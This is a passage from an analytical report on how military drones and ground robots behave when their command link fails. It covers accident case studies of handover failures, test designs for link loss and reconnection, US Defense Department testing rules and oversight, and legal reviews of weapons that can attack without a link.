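The researchers had placed relay radios around the course, so the links mostly stayed up. The experiment shows how robots perform without commands, but not whether they detect a lost link or start the right routine. Repeating the runs without commands, but with the links cut at random moments, would test both.

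### What a ground trial has to measure

A ground robot that loses its link may be among people the whole time, whereas an aircraft usually stays away from them until it lands. A ground robot trial therefore needs measurements that a flight test can mostly leave out. The pass rules below are only examples.

| Measurement | How to obtain it | Example of a pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping place | Survey where the robot stops and compare it with a map of acceptable places | Never on a crossing, a bridge or a blind bend |
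| Obstruction of others | Measure the width left for other vehicles, and how long any blockage lasts | At least 3.5 metres clear within two minutes |
| Risk to people nearby | Place dummies around and behind the robot, and record its speed and closest approach | Never moves within 5 metres of a dummy |
| Ease of capture | Time how long the robot stands unattended, and check whether its weapons lock and its stored data become unreadable | Both within one minute of a confirmed threat |

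The last two rules can conflict with the others. A robot that moves off a road to clear it may drive towards people on the verge, and friendly troops may be unable to push aside one that locks itself completely. Testers should therefore score the robot on all four rules in the same run.

Testers also need to choose where to cut the link. Suppose a 2-kilometre route has a possible stopping point every ten metres, and 30 of the 200 points are unacceptable. If the link were equally likely to fail at every point, 15 per cent of losses would leave the robot at an unacceptable one. If losses are three times as likely at those points, because buildings surround the junctions, the figure rises to 35 per cent. Before the trial, testers can drive the route with a working link and record the signal at each point, then make most of their cuts where the signal was weakest.

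## What happens when the link comes back

When a link comes back, the vehicle has to stop following its lost-link routine and obey an operator again. This transfer of control, like one between two control stations, is called a *handover of authority*. Commands sent during the outage may still be waiting in a radio or server. The operator's levers may still be set for what the aircraft was doing before the link failed. Two stations may both try to take control, or each may leave it to the other. The operator has to work out what the vehicle did while the link was down, sometimes within seconds.

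Ignoring every returning signal would be dangerous too. Regaining control let crews recover the Fire Scout near Washington in 2010 and steer the errant Reaper into a mountainside in 2009.

### Eight seconds on a runway

On 28 April 2015 a crew was launching an MQ-1B Predator from a base in US Central Command's area. US Air Force investigators found that the uplink was weak before take-off. The pilot had left the transmitter on the aircraft's default start-up frequency, and the transmitter was producing less than 1 per cent of its intended power. Two other ground antennas were transmitting on the same frequency or within 1 megahertz of it, although the flight manual requires a gap of 5 megahertz.

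| Time after the uplink failed | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | About 20 seconds into the take-off run, just above 40 knots, the uplink fails. The software applies full power and tries to hold the runway heading. The aircraft is drifting left, and the pilot adds more and more right rudder because it isn't responding. |
| About 2 s | The pilot orders the sensor operator to switch off the uplink. |
| 2 to 8 s | The pilot repeats the order and tells the sensor operator to get up. |
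| Some time before 8 s | The uplink returns for a moment. The aircraft receives commands for idle throttle and a large right rudder deflection, and swings right. The pilot applies left rudder, but the uplink fails again. The software goes back to full power and centres the nose wheel. |
| About 8 s | The sensor operator turns off the antenna's power. |

The aircraft left the runway at about 30 degrees to its original heading. At that angle and a speed of 40 knots, an aircraft moves sideways at about 10 metres a second, so it would get from the middle of a 45-metre-wide runway to the edge in just over two seconds. With the nose wheel centred, the software could steer only with the rudder. The aircraft never reached take-off speed, and the rough ground tore off its landing gear and tails.

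The pilot was commanding that much rudder at that moment, so software that discarded old messages would have let it through. The command was too large because the pilot had kept adding rudder without seeing any response. Automatic controllers can have a similar fault, called *windup*, in which the controller keeps increasing its command while the machine can't respond, and the machine overshoots once it can. Requiring several seconds of unbroken contact before restoring control, as some designs do, would probably have blocked this command.

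The crew's one-step drill was meant to do the same job. During a launch, the sensor operator has to stand up and turn off a switch. But this operator was handling a launch unsupervised for the first time, and had spent 97 per cent of about 930 flight hours on satellite missions, where the pilot does that step from an on-screen menu. More training might have shortened the delay, but a rule in the aircraft's software would not depend on how quickly the operator acted.

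A similar hazard arose during the MQ-9 landing at Kanoya in 2023, when the aircraft lost its uplink and its software made it take off again. If the uplink returns just after takeoff, the pilot regains control of the aircraft with the levers still set to slow it down on the runway.

### The lever at Nogales

Handing control from one console to another in the same room can also go wrong. On 25 April 2006 a Predator B, which the US Air Force calls the MQ-9, was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. The US National Transportation Safety Board's letter *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes a control station with two nearly identical consoles. One was normally used to fly the aircraft and the other to work its camera, but either could do either job. The *condition lever* had a different function in each role.

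| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel on | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Fuel off | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to reduce drag | Closes the iris |

The pilot's console froze, so he moved to the camera console. He was in a hurry and didn't use the checklist, which required him to match the levers on the two consoles first. The camera console's lever was in the middle position, so the console cut off the fuel when it took control of the aircraft.

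The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The main display on his new console was not showing engine data. An alarm sounded, but the system used the same tone for every warning. A technician thought the alarm meant they had lost the satellite link, according to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, which reproduces parts of the board's factual report.

The pilot then shut down the ground antenna, expecting the lost-link routine to take the aircraft up to 15,000 feet. The aircraft started the routine, but without engine power it could only descend. Now running on its battery, it switched off its satellite link and transponder to save power. Its automatic ignition needed the satellite link, so the engine couldn't restart by itself.

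An instructor, who should have been in the room throughout, arrived soon after the pilot cut the link and saw that the controls were in the wrong position. By then the aircraft was too low to contact (Werfelman, 2007, *Reining in the UAs*). It crashed within 100 yards (91 metres) of a house, but hurt nobody.

The second console had been working all along. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly, but cutting the link made a restart impossible.

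The consoles had already locked up nine times in three months, including twice before take-off on the day of the accident. In July 2004, a change of operating position had cut off the fuel to a similar aircraft flown for the Coast Guard, stopping its engine, but the crew restarted it.

The board sent Customs and Border Protection 17 recommendations. Those most relevant to handovers called on it to:

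- modify the system so that crews can't shut down the engine by accident
- provide clear warnings of serious faults, in order of urgency
- find and correct the cause of the console lockups
- provide a way to restart the engine during the lost-link routine without a line-of-sight link
- plan lost-link routes that can end in a safe place to crash, and train pilots in what the aircraft will do
- have a backup pilot, or someone who provides equivalent safety, readily available.

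Another proposal after the accident was to block any transfer of control while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. The board couldn't yet judge whether this would work because it had not received the design details.

### Cutting the link on purpose

Another pilot deliberately handed control to the aircraft on 18 January 2023, while a contractor's crew was launching an MQ-9 from Victorville, California. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2024) reports that the crew had missed a faulty reading of the angle between the wings and the airflow. Warnings began as the aircraft reached its lift-off speed of 78 knots, and the sensor operator called for an abort. As the aircraft left the ground, the pilot said "Kill the GDT", meaning the ground antenna. The aircraft rose no more than 18 feet (5.5 metres), hit the runway and veered off it, causing $16.1 million of damage.

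Investigators named the decision to cut the link as the primary cause. When they left the link on in a simulator, the aircraft still stalled and hit the runway hard, but they kept control of it and stopped it on the runway. This supports their conclusion, though hard landings are difficult to simulate accurately.

| Case | Why the crew cut the link | What the aircraft needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
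| Nogales, 2006 | It was losing height for no obvious reason | Engine power | It descended out of contact |
| MQ-1B, April 2015 | To protect the automatic take-off | A heading along the runway | The cut came after the harmful command |
| MQ-9, May 2017 | The procedure for a lost downlink required it | An up-to-date route | It ran out of fuel |
| Victorville, 2023 | Warnings during lift-off | Enough height and speed to climb away | It hit the runway |
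| MQ-9 with a failed generator | To save battery power on the way to another airfield | Enough charge to land | The next crew gained control but had to ditch it |

In the last case, from another U.S. Air Force accident report, the satellite downlink dropped briefly, and when it came back the pilot saw that the generator had failed.

Deliberately cutting the link may work more often than these cases suggest, because a cut that works produces no accident report. But crews could check more before cutting it. While the downlink still works, the station has most of the data it needs to calculate whether the aircraft can fly its routine, and it could display the result beside the switch. At Nogales, such a display could have warned the pilot that the engine had no power.

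The Victorville crew should have left the link on, because it was still working and the pilot could see how the aircraft responded. In the April 2015 accident, the returning link delivered a command that the pilot had built up without any response from the aircraft, and the crew cut the link too late. A reasonable rule is to keep a working link and be wary of a returning one, although two accidents are weak evidence for it.

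### Two stations and nobody in control

On 24 November 2015, an MQ-9's generator failed in flight. According to the U.S. Air Force report, the aircraft's crew arranged for another crew, at an airfield 20 minutes away, to land it. The airfield crew took control at about 14,000 feet and typed "ours" in a chat window. The first crew's display immediately showed reverse thrust, a setting for slowing down on the ground. The aircraft slowed to about 75 knots and stalled.

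The airfield crew typed "take it back", but the aircraft had already lost its link. It fell about 8,000 feet (2,400 metres) in under a minute with neither crew in control. The first crew then regained contact by satellite, but all three units that move the control surfaces had failed, so the crew crashed it in an unpopulated area.

The airfield crew had not calibrated their station for an MQ-9. Their throttle may have been in a sensible position and still sent the wrong command, so a check that only compared lever positions could have missed the problem. The station needs to compare the command it is about to send with what the aircraft is doing, which should catch a command for reverse thrust at 14,000 feet.

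Better messages between the two crews can't remove all doubt about who is in charge. If station A offers control and station B confirms, B can't tell whether its confirmation arrived. If A then acknowledges the confirmation, A can't tell whether B received the acknowledgement. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and no number of messages over an unreliable link solves it.

A practical solution is for the vehicle to hold the only authoritative record of who controls it. Its software issues a new, higher number each time control passes to another station, and rejects commands that carry an older number. Operators who wrongly believe they are in control then can't steer the vehicle. If the software also issues a new number when the link returns, it will reject commands left over from before the link was lost.

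### A handover in six steps

1. **Identify the station.** The vehicle checks that the signal comes from a station with permission to take control, and sends that station a new control number.

2. **Discard stale commands.** A station that sends ten steering commands a second could queue 200 of them in a 20-second outage. The vehicle should reject them all. It also needs an age limit for new steering commands, but the limit must be longer than the normal delay. With a one-second satellite delay, a half-second limit would block every command. An order such as "photograph the bridge" may still be wanted, so the station should ask the operator whether to send it again.

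3. **Compare the controls with the vehicle's state.** The station calculates the commands that its levers would send and blocks the transfer if they don't suit what the vehicle is doing. It should also show the operator which lever to move.

4. **Report what the vehicle did.** The operator needs to know when the link failed, which routine started, where the vehicle went, what faults or fuel problems it has, and what it will do next. An armed vehicle should also report the state of its weapons.

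5. **Require explicit acceptance.** A returning signal doesn't show that anybody is ready to take over, so the vehicle should continue its routine until an operator accepts control. (After the harbour accident of 2025, engineers added a physical button to the drone boats to block accidental commands, which is a similar safeguard.)

6. **Allow refusal.** An operator who isn't ready should be able to leave the vehicle on its routine. The vehicle's software should also be able to refuse a transfer at a dangerous moment, as long as it tells the operator that it has done so.

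When control passes from one station to another, the previous station should stay ready to take it back for a few minutes. In August 2017 an MQ-1B pitched down 27 seconds after one crew had handed it to another at Incirlik in Turkey, according to Air Force Times. The new crew lost their video, but the previous crew still had theirs and tried to regain control. A better handover probably wouldn't have saved the aircraft, because an electrical failure had jammed part of the tail.

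The six-step handover would take about 12 to 16 seconds over a satellite link, assuming three exchanges of messages at 0.5 to 2 seconds each and 10 seconds for the operator to read the report. An aircraft circling at altitude can easily wait that long, but one on a take-off run can't.

On a runway, it may be safest to refuse the transfer until the aircraft has stopped or climbed, unless it is heading for the runway's edge and a pilot could still steer it back. One compromise is to accept steering commands immediately but phase them in over a second or two. The momentary signal of April 2015 might then have moved the rudder only a little.

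### Mode confusion

Carrigan, Long and colleagues attribute the Nogales pilot's mistake partly to *mode confusion* in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*. Mode confusion means believing a machine is in one mode when it is in another. The lever was still in its camera setting when it began to control fuel. After the pilot cut the link, the crew believed the aircraft was circling at a steady height, but it was gliding towards the ground.

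Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommend a warning and a lockout if someone tries to transfer control while the levers don't match. They argue that training alone is not enough because people will still make mistakes. They note that most of the pilot's drone experience was on the Predator A, whose condition lever doesn't need matching.

A lockout that compares the new console with a frozen one may be using old data, so it should compare the new console with the aircraft itself. A lockout also protects the aircraft only while control is passing between consoles. Air Education and Training Command's *AETC officials release findings from Holloman MQ-9 accident investigation* describes a December 2021 accident in which nobody was changing consoles. Seconds after take-off, the pilot pulled the condition lever back by mistake instead of pushing the flap lever forward,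 and the engine lost all power.

Taking control back from working automation can also be risky. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* describes a pilot who switched off automatic take-off control 21 seconds after leaving the ground. This broke no rule, and the unit's crews were used to it because the airspace around their home base required early turns. But investigators found that waiting until the aircraft was higher would have left more time to recover from any problem during the handover.

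Experiments show that the vehicle's software can cause confusion too. Early in the simulated take-offs by Chambers and colleagues, the software ignored requests for manual control, and an operator could easily believe that the request had worked. The simulator runs after the Victorville crash tested whether people who never gave up control could save the aircraft. Neither experiment measured how long somebody needs to understand a vehicle that has been acting alone, so trials have to measure that directly.

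### Testing the return

Testers should restore the link at the moments when a wrong command would do the most harm. For a take-off run, they could bring it back at half-second intervals over the first 10 seconds after the loss, for 0.2, 1 or 5 seconds. They should also vary the operator's control positions, for example neutral, full left rudder, full right rudder, idle throttle and full throttle. That makes 300 simulator runs, which would take less than seven hours at the 80 seconds per run that Chambers and colleagues achieved. The operator should be free to keep moving the controls while the aircraft isn't responding, since that is how the rudder command built up in 2015.

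A flickering link needs a separate test. A link that works for one second in every five returns 60 times in five minutes, so a bad command could get through at any of 60 points. Testers should also check that the vehicle's safety timers keep running when the link briefly returns. If every return restarts a one-hour limit on holding, the vehicle could circle until it runs out of fuel.

To test what happens when two stations call at once, testers can send both requests within a tenth of a second and vary the delay on each link. They should then interrupt each stage of an ordinary transfer from station A to station B.

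| When the link fails | Acceptable result |
|---|---|
| Before B's acceptance reaches the vehicle | A keeps control |
| B's link, just after B gains control | The vehicle offers control to A, and follows its lost-link routine if A doesn't accept |
| A's link, before A learns that B has control | B keeps control, and A's commands have no effect when its link returns |
| Both links, at any stage | The vehicle follows its lost-link routine |

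Recent flights have shown that a planned handover of control between distant sites can work, but they apparently didn't test an interrupted one. Seapower's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026), a company release of 28 October, describes September flights of an uncrewed UH-72 helicopter in Texas. People more than 20 kilometres from the main team took control with a portable tablet, commanded a series of autonomous behaviours and handed the helicopter back. Airbus doesn't mention cutting a link during the transfer, rejecting a request for control or having two stations compete for it.

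*How Airbus is using Starlink to control pilotless cargo helicopters* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes five demonstrations for the US Army in which operators sent commands from up to 70 miles (113 kilometres) away and a safety pilot on board never touched the controls. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Ship Operates Boeing MQ-25 From Afar In New Test* reports that a Navy ship controlled an MQ-25 drone thousands of miles away. Handing over control is more useful at greater distances, but neither account mentions a handover that failed partway.

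In the last test, the vehicle runs its lost-link routine for half an hour, and an operator who has seen none of it sits down at the station as the link returns. Before the operator takes control, testers ask where the vehicle is, what mode it is in, what it did, what is wrong with it and what it will do next. They compare the answers with the vehicle's log, then record the operator's first commands. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one operator in ten would give a dangerous first command, they would need 29 operators in a row who didn't give one. In some runs the link should return with nobody at the station, and the vehicle should pass only if it continues its routine.

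## What official test rules require

US rules require a military programme to run only some of the tests described in earlier sections. Neither of the two main binding documents sets out a test for losing a command link, so such a test gets into the plan only if somebody argues that a more general requirement covers it.

### Binding rules and advice

The two binding documents, both from the Department of Defense, took effect on 9 December 2024. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) covers operational testing of all kinds of military systems, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous ones.

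Two newer Department of Defense guidebooks offer advice to developmental testers. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* came out in February 2025. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* followed in September and describes itself as "not a directive".

| Document | Status | Testing covered | Closest it comes to a lost link |
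|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 5000.98 | Binding | Operational, all systems | Tests must include enemy interference and crowded radio bands |
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding | Operational, AI-enabled and autonomous systems | Testers must check whether users can predict what the system does outside its expected conditions |
| AI guidebook | Advice | Developmental, mainly machine learning | Test throughout development, and add mathematical proofs to physical tests |
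| Autonomy guidebook | Advice | Developmental, autonomous systems | Test the fail-safes for when an expected human doesn't intervene |

A programme manager arranges the money, data and equipment for testing, while a government test agency, such as the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, plans and runs the operational tests. The manufacturer's staff may take part in these tests only to the extent that they would support the system in real operations. That limit matters for link-loss tests because an engineer who knows an undocumented way to restart a radio could hide a fault that an ordinary crew could not fix.

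### What the rules ask about communications and fallback

The instruction requires operational tests in "contested, congested, and constrained" environments. A contested environment is one that an enemy disrupts, for example by jamming. A congested one is crowded with other military and civilian systems, as when interference from a nearby aircraft cut an MQ-9's downlink in June 2021. In a constrained one, regulations limit what the armed forces may use. Testers must also measure how a mission suffers when systems exchange information less well.

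A tester could reasonably argue that these requirements include cutting the link to any drone an enemy is likely to jam. But a programme could also fly its drone past a jammer too weak to break the link and report that it had tested in a contested environment. Neither binding document sets the number of link losses to test, a minimum length of outage or an acceptable failure rate. Each programme must set those figures, and the rules for passing, in its own test strategy.

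The manual also requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including "when the system exits the expected performance envelope", and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. During a lost link, a crew can still predict what the vehicle will do, but can't correct it. They can only warn other people and prepare to take control back, so a test has to score those actions.

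The manual also requires testers to support safeguards for systems in service, such as "automated alert or disengage systems" and ways to revert to "safer modes". As with a run-time monitor, testers should count a safeguard only if it still works without the link.

The autonomy guidebook distinguishes systems in which a human approves each decision, systems in which a human watches and steps in when necessary, and systems that run with no human oversight. One vehicle may move between all three, and a lost link forces such a transition. The guidebook advises testing the vehicle with and without human involvement, testing the transitions, and testing the fail-safes for when a human should intervene but doesn't.

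In one of the guidebook's examples, an autonomous ground vehicle meets a construction crew, pulls over, and signals a control room for a remote operator to steer it through. If the link is down, the signal doesn't arrive and the vehicle waits at the roadside. The advice is needed because a test that always had an operator ready to answer would not reveal this problem.

### Systems that fall between the documents

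The specialised documents offer little guidance on testing ordinary lost-link routines. The AI guidebook doesn't focus on systems whose only AI is a set of rules written by people, on the grounds that standard software testing is good enough for them. The autonomy guidebook excludes both automatic systems without complex rules and the automation of tasks in human-operated systems. A hand-flown drone that climbs and flies home when it loses its uplink could fall outside both guidebooks, yet such routines were involved in most of the accidents described earlier.

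The manual doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The Pentagon intends to update it when test procedures for these methods mature. The binding procedures written for AI therefore wouldn't cover a drone that used such software to choose its actions after losing contact with its operator.

The general instruction still applies to both kinds of system, so both must be tested, but their testers would have to work out for themselves which link losses to try.

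### Monitoring and retesting after a change

Both binding documents still apply after a system enters service. The instruction requires programme managers to set "clear and quantifiable" triggers for evaluating a system again, such as the passage of time or a change of mission. Each test strategy must include a plan for *regression testing*, or repeating old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. The manual also requires a plan to monitor for changes in the design or surroundings that call for more tests, and it requires testers to record how each AI model has changed between versions.

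Test agencies also need a way to review old data that later hardware or software changes may have undermined. Suppose an update lengthens a drone's lost-link timeout from 10 to 30 seconds. Earlier measurements of radio range would still be valid, but every result that depended on when the drone turned for home would be out of date. Testers could easily miss this if the release notes described the update as a minor settings change.

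For weapons, the US directive on autonomy (covered in the next section) is stricter. According to an excerpt in the autonomy guidebook, each new operating state needs its own tests if the Pentagon's operational test office asks for them, and changing the rules for moving between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. Lost-link logic consists largely of these transition rules. The guidebook recommends applying the directive's principles to unarmed autonomous systems too.

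### Airworthiness rules

Airworthiness rules address whether an aircraft can fly without undue danger to people. NATO's STANAG 4671, an airworthiness standard for fixed-wing military drones, requires designers to plan for loss of the command link, whether or not an enemy is jamming it. This makes it a more useful starting point than the US test instruction, which covers a lost link only as a possible result of interference.

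But an airworthy routine may still be a poor one in war, if an enemy can send the drone home by jamming it. The US instruction leaves programme managers to decide which certifications their system needs, including airworthiness, and requires them to plan certification tests together with the system's other tests. A test flight that cuts the link for airworthiness certification could then also give operational testers data, if the conditions were realistic enough.

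Outside the United States, the broadest public statement is a 2023 political declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by the time the autonomy guidebook came out. Those states include Britain, France, Japan and Australia, but not Russia, China or India. The declaration is much less specific than an airworthiness standard. It calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life and for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

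### The office that approves the tests

Because the rules leave so much to each programme, the people who approve test plans have a lot of influence over whether a link-loss test happens. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress set up in 1983, approves the plans for programmes on its oversight list, and operational tests of those systems can't begin until it does. The largest programmes also can't go beyond low-rate production until DOT&E has reported to the defence secretary and Congress.

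On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function the law didn't require and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives figures that show the effect.

| | Before the order | Shortly after | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Posts for naval systems | 15 | 6 | 8 |
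| Posts for land systems | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | |

Posts fell by about half between May 2025 and January 2026, while the oversight list shrank by about a third, so the average number of programmes per post rose from 3.0 to about 3.8. Not all of the list's reduction reflects lost scrutiny, because DOT&E merged some entries and removed others that no longer met its criteria.

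Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they didn't know well, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Robert Behler, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, warned that about 30 people could not do everything the law requires of the office, CBS News reported.

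Many new systems are not on the list. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a route for fielding equipment quickly. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E received $10.6 million to oversee more of the programmes that use it. By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests.

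### What the latest annual report shows

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, lists uncrewed systems among the areas where the Pentagon lacks the means to test properly. It recommends test areas where several uncrewed vehicles can operate together safely, with radio frequencies set aside for them. It also recommends simulated ranges for autonomous systems, and more and better equipment to imitate enemy jammers, including those that target data links. Without that equipment, programmes may have nowhere to test their lost-link routines under realistic jamming.

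The office judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations covering all kinds of systems, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The reasons for the lower ratings included a lack of operational tests before early fielding and test versions that differed from those going into service. Two large naval drones are examples of these problems.

The Navy proposed to support a production decision on the MQ-25, a tanker drone for aircraft carriers, with data from flights of a Boeing-owned prototype between 2019 and 2021. DOT&E's *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* calls an assessment based on those flights inadequate, partly because the prototype had different communications and a different network design, and flew with Boeing's ground station instead of the Lockheed Martin one planned for the fleet. Those differences would matter even more in a lost-link test,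 because nearly everything connecting the operator to the aircraft was different. The Navy's own aircraft first flew on 25 April 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

The MQ-4C Triton, a long-range surveillance drone, entered service in 2023 without completing its initial operational test. According to DOT&E's *MQ-4C Triton*, the Navy has since fielded five further versions without operationally testing their effectiveness or reliability. The main obstacle to testing has been the drone's equipment for intercepting signals. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Navy's Management of the MQ-4C Triton* (2025) concluded that the programme office had not corrected faults found in developmental testing, which kept the aircraft out of the operational test.

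Neither public entry describes what the drone does when it loses its link. DOT&E has reported some of its findings on the Triton only in classified reports, which may cover the subject. When a DOT&E report is classified or otherwise restricted, the law requires the office to send Congress an unclassified version at the same time, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). That version could still reasonably leave out how a drone responds to jamming, since an enemy would want to know.

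### Contractor-led or independent testing

The annual report also sets out a plan to overhaul test policy and to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. There is a good case for this. Faults are cheaper to fix early, and the manufacturer has the simulators, source code and engineers to find them. Traditional tests also cannot keep up with software changes. If a team releases a new version every two weeks, the results of a three-month operational test describe software about six versions old. Troops who need a drone now may also be better off using one with known faults than waiting for a thorough report.

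One argument for independent testing is that a manufacturer loses money when its product fails. Another is that a company that overlooked a situation when it wrote the software will probably overlook it again when it writes the tests. The MQ-25 flights also show that data a company gathers for its own purposes may not fit the decision that officials later want to base on them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, argues that the Air Force's own test centre may lack the clout to get problems fixed. DOT&E's annual report, by contrast, attracts attention from the press and Congress.

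Manufacturers are better placed than independent testers to run thousands of simulated link losses after each software change. Independent testers should choose some of the cases, check that the fault-injection equipment really cuts the link, and run the live trials with service crews. Combining the two groups' test schedules does little harm as long as the manufacturer doesn't decide what counts as a pass.

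The manual requires testers of AI to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, so that nobody can tune the software to pass. They could withhold link-loss scripts in the same way. The earlier arithmetic on trials without a failure would then apply, provided that the testers drew the withheld losses at random from the conditions expected in service. It would not apply to scripts that the manufacturer had used to correct the software, no matter how many the drone passed. The withheld set works only once, because after a failure the developers need to see the script to fix the fault, and the testers then need new scripts.

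## Legal reviews of weapons that can act without a link

Testers find out what a weapon does after it loses its link. A government lawyer then has to decide whether using a weapon that behaves that way would break the law of war. If the weapon can attack while out of contact, the lawyer mainly needs results from test runs in which nobody could stop it.

### The duty to review a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review every new weapon they study, develop, buy or adopt. They must determine whether using the weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This *weapons review* covers normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Expected use includes losing the link if a force plans to fly the weapon near enemy jammers.

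More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not. The protocol lets each member decide who does the review and what evidence the reviewers need, and states rarely publish the results.

States outside the treaty can require reviews under their own rules, as the United States does. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) allowed the deputy defense secretary to waive most of the special requirements for an autonomous weapon in an urgent military need, but not the legal review. Türkiye stated at UN talks in September 2026 that each state should conduct reviews in line with its own obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. The bans on attacking civilians and on indiscriminate attacks still bind a state outside the treaty, and without a review it may discover too late that a weapon can't comply.

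### Why the mode without a link needs its own review

If a drone suggests targets but fires only at those its operator approves, a reviewer may find it lawful largely because a person checks each target. If the same drone selects its own targets when an enemy jams it, that reason no longer applies while the link is down. The reviewer has to assess the drone as a weapon without an operator.

The chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons took a similar view in September, saying that the group's description of such a weapon depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or main function. A drone that could select and attack targets on its own only while jammed would therefore count as an autonomous weapon.

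US policy depends more on how the weapon is meant to be used. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior approval for most weapons with any mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously. A manufacturer could describe attacking while jammed as a backup feature instead of a mode. The reviewer should judge the weapon by what it did when testers cut the link, whatever the manufacturer calls that behavior.

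### What the law requires of each attack

The rule of *distinction* requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects. A weapon that does this by itself will make mistakes, and their number depends heavily on where it searches. Suppose its software recognises 95 per cent of missile launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian lorries for launchers. In an area with 5 launchers and 10 lorries, about 2 per cent of the objects it identifies as launchers will be lorries. In an area with 5 launchers and 500 lorries, the share rises to 51 per cent, and using the weapon there would be hard to defend.

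*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Both can change during a flight. A family may take shelter beside a targeted missile launcher, or the launcher may fire its last missile and become less important. Software can count people near a target but cannot measure military advantage from sensor data.

Article 57 of the protocol, on precautions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, that it has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. With a working link, an operator who sees an ambulance arrive can call the weapon off. If only the uplink has failed, the operator may see the ambulance on live video but be unable to call the weapon off. If both directions have failed, the operator may never find out that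 it arrived.

Article 57 still applies when a commander chooses a weapon that nobody can recall. Before launch, it requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm.

### Deciding before launch

A commander who can't reach a weapon can't cancel its attack. The commander therefore has to launch it only where circumstances are unlikely to change in a way that matters, and make sure it stops by itself when that is no longer true. Commanders usually do this by limiting the weapon's area, operating time and types of target. The commander can find out who is in a small area, and that information is more likely to stay true if the weapon operates only for a short time.

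The type of target matters because some objects are military only in certain circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A weapon launched while the bus is carrying soldiers could hit it after it has returned to civilian use. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

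The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), includes limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. The limit on attacks is useful after a lost link because it caps the damage from a repeated mistake.

### A rule from 1907

International law regulated weapons beyond anyone's control long before drones existed. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed.

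A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, and it can't distinguish a warship from a ferry. The treaty requires the mine to become harmless soon after human control ends, but doesn't require it to distinguish between ships.

One hour would be a poor limit for an aircraft. In that time, a mine drifting at 1 knot moves 1.85 kilometres, while a drone flying at 40 metres a second covers 144 kilometres. To keep the drone within 1.85 kilometres of where it lost contact by time alone, its authority would have to expire after 46 seconds. A modern version of the rule therefore needs a limit on area as well.

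The convention covers only mines and torpedoes, and it applies only if every state fighting in the war has joined it. It is a useful precedent for weapons that lose contact, but it doesn't govern drones.

### Objections to strict limits

A lawful weapon doesn't always need a recall command. Artillery crews can't recall a shell, and nobody considers artillery unlawful for that reason. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it dives onto a target) may stay in the air for hours. Some cruise missiles also fly for an hour or more and can't be recalled, but they are usually aimed at a fixed place that planners have already checked. A long flight without recall is much easier to justify against a fixed target, which supports the case for limits.

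One military objection is that strict limits reward jamming, the same problem that led DARPA to let its CODE drones continue on the commander's last intent. But the limits can vary by location. A commander might allow an hour against a warship in an empty stretch of sea and no time in a town. Some attacks that could have succeeded would still fail, which is acceptable under the law of war.

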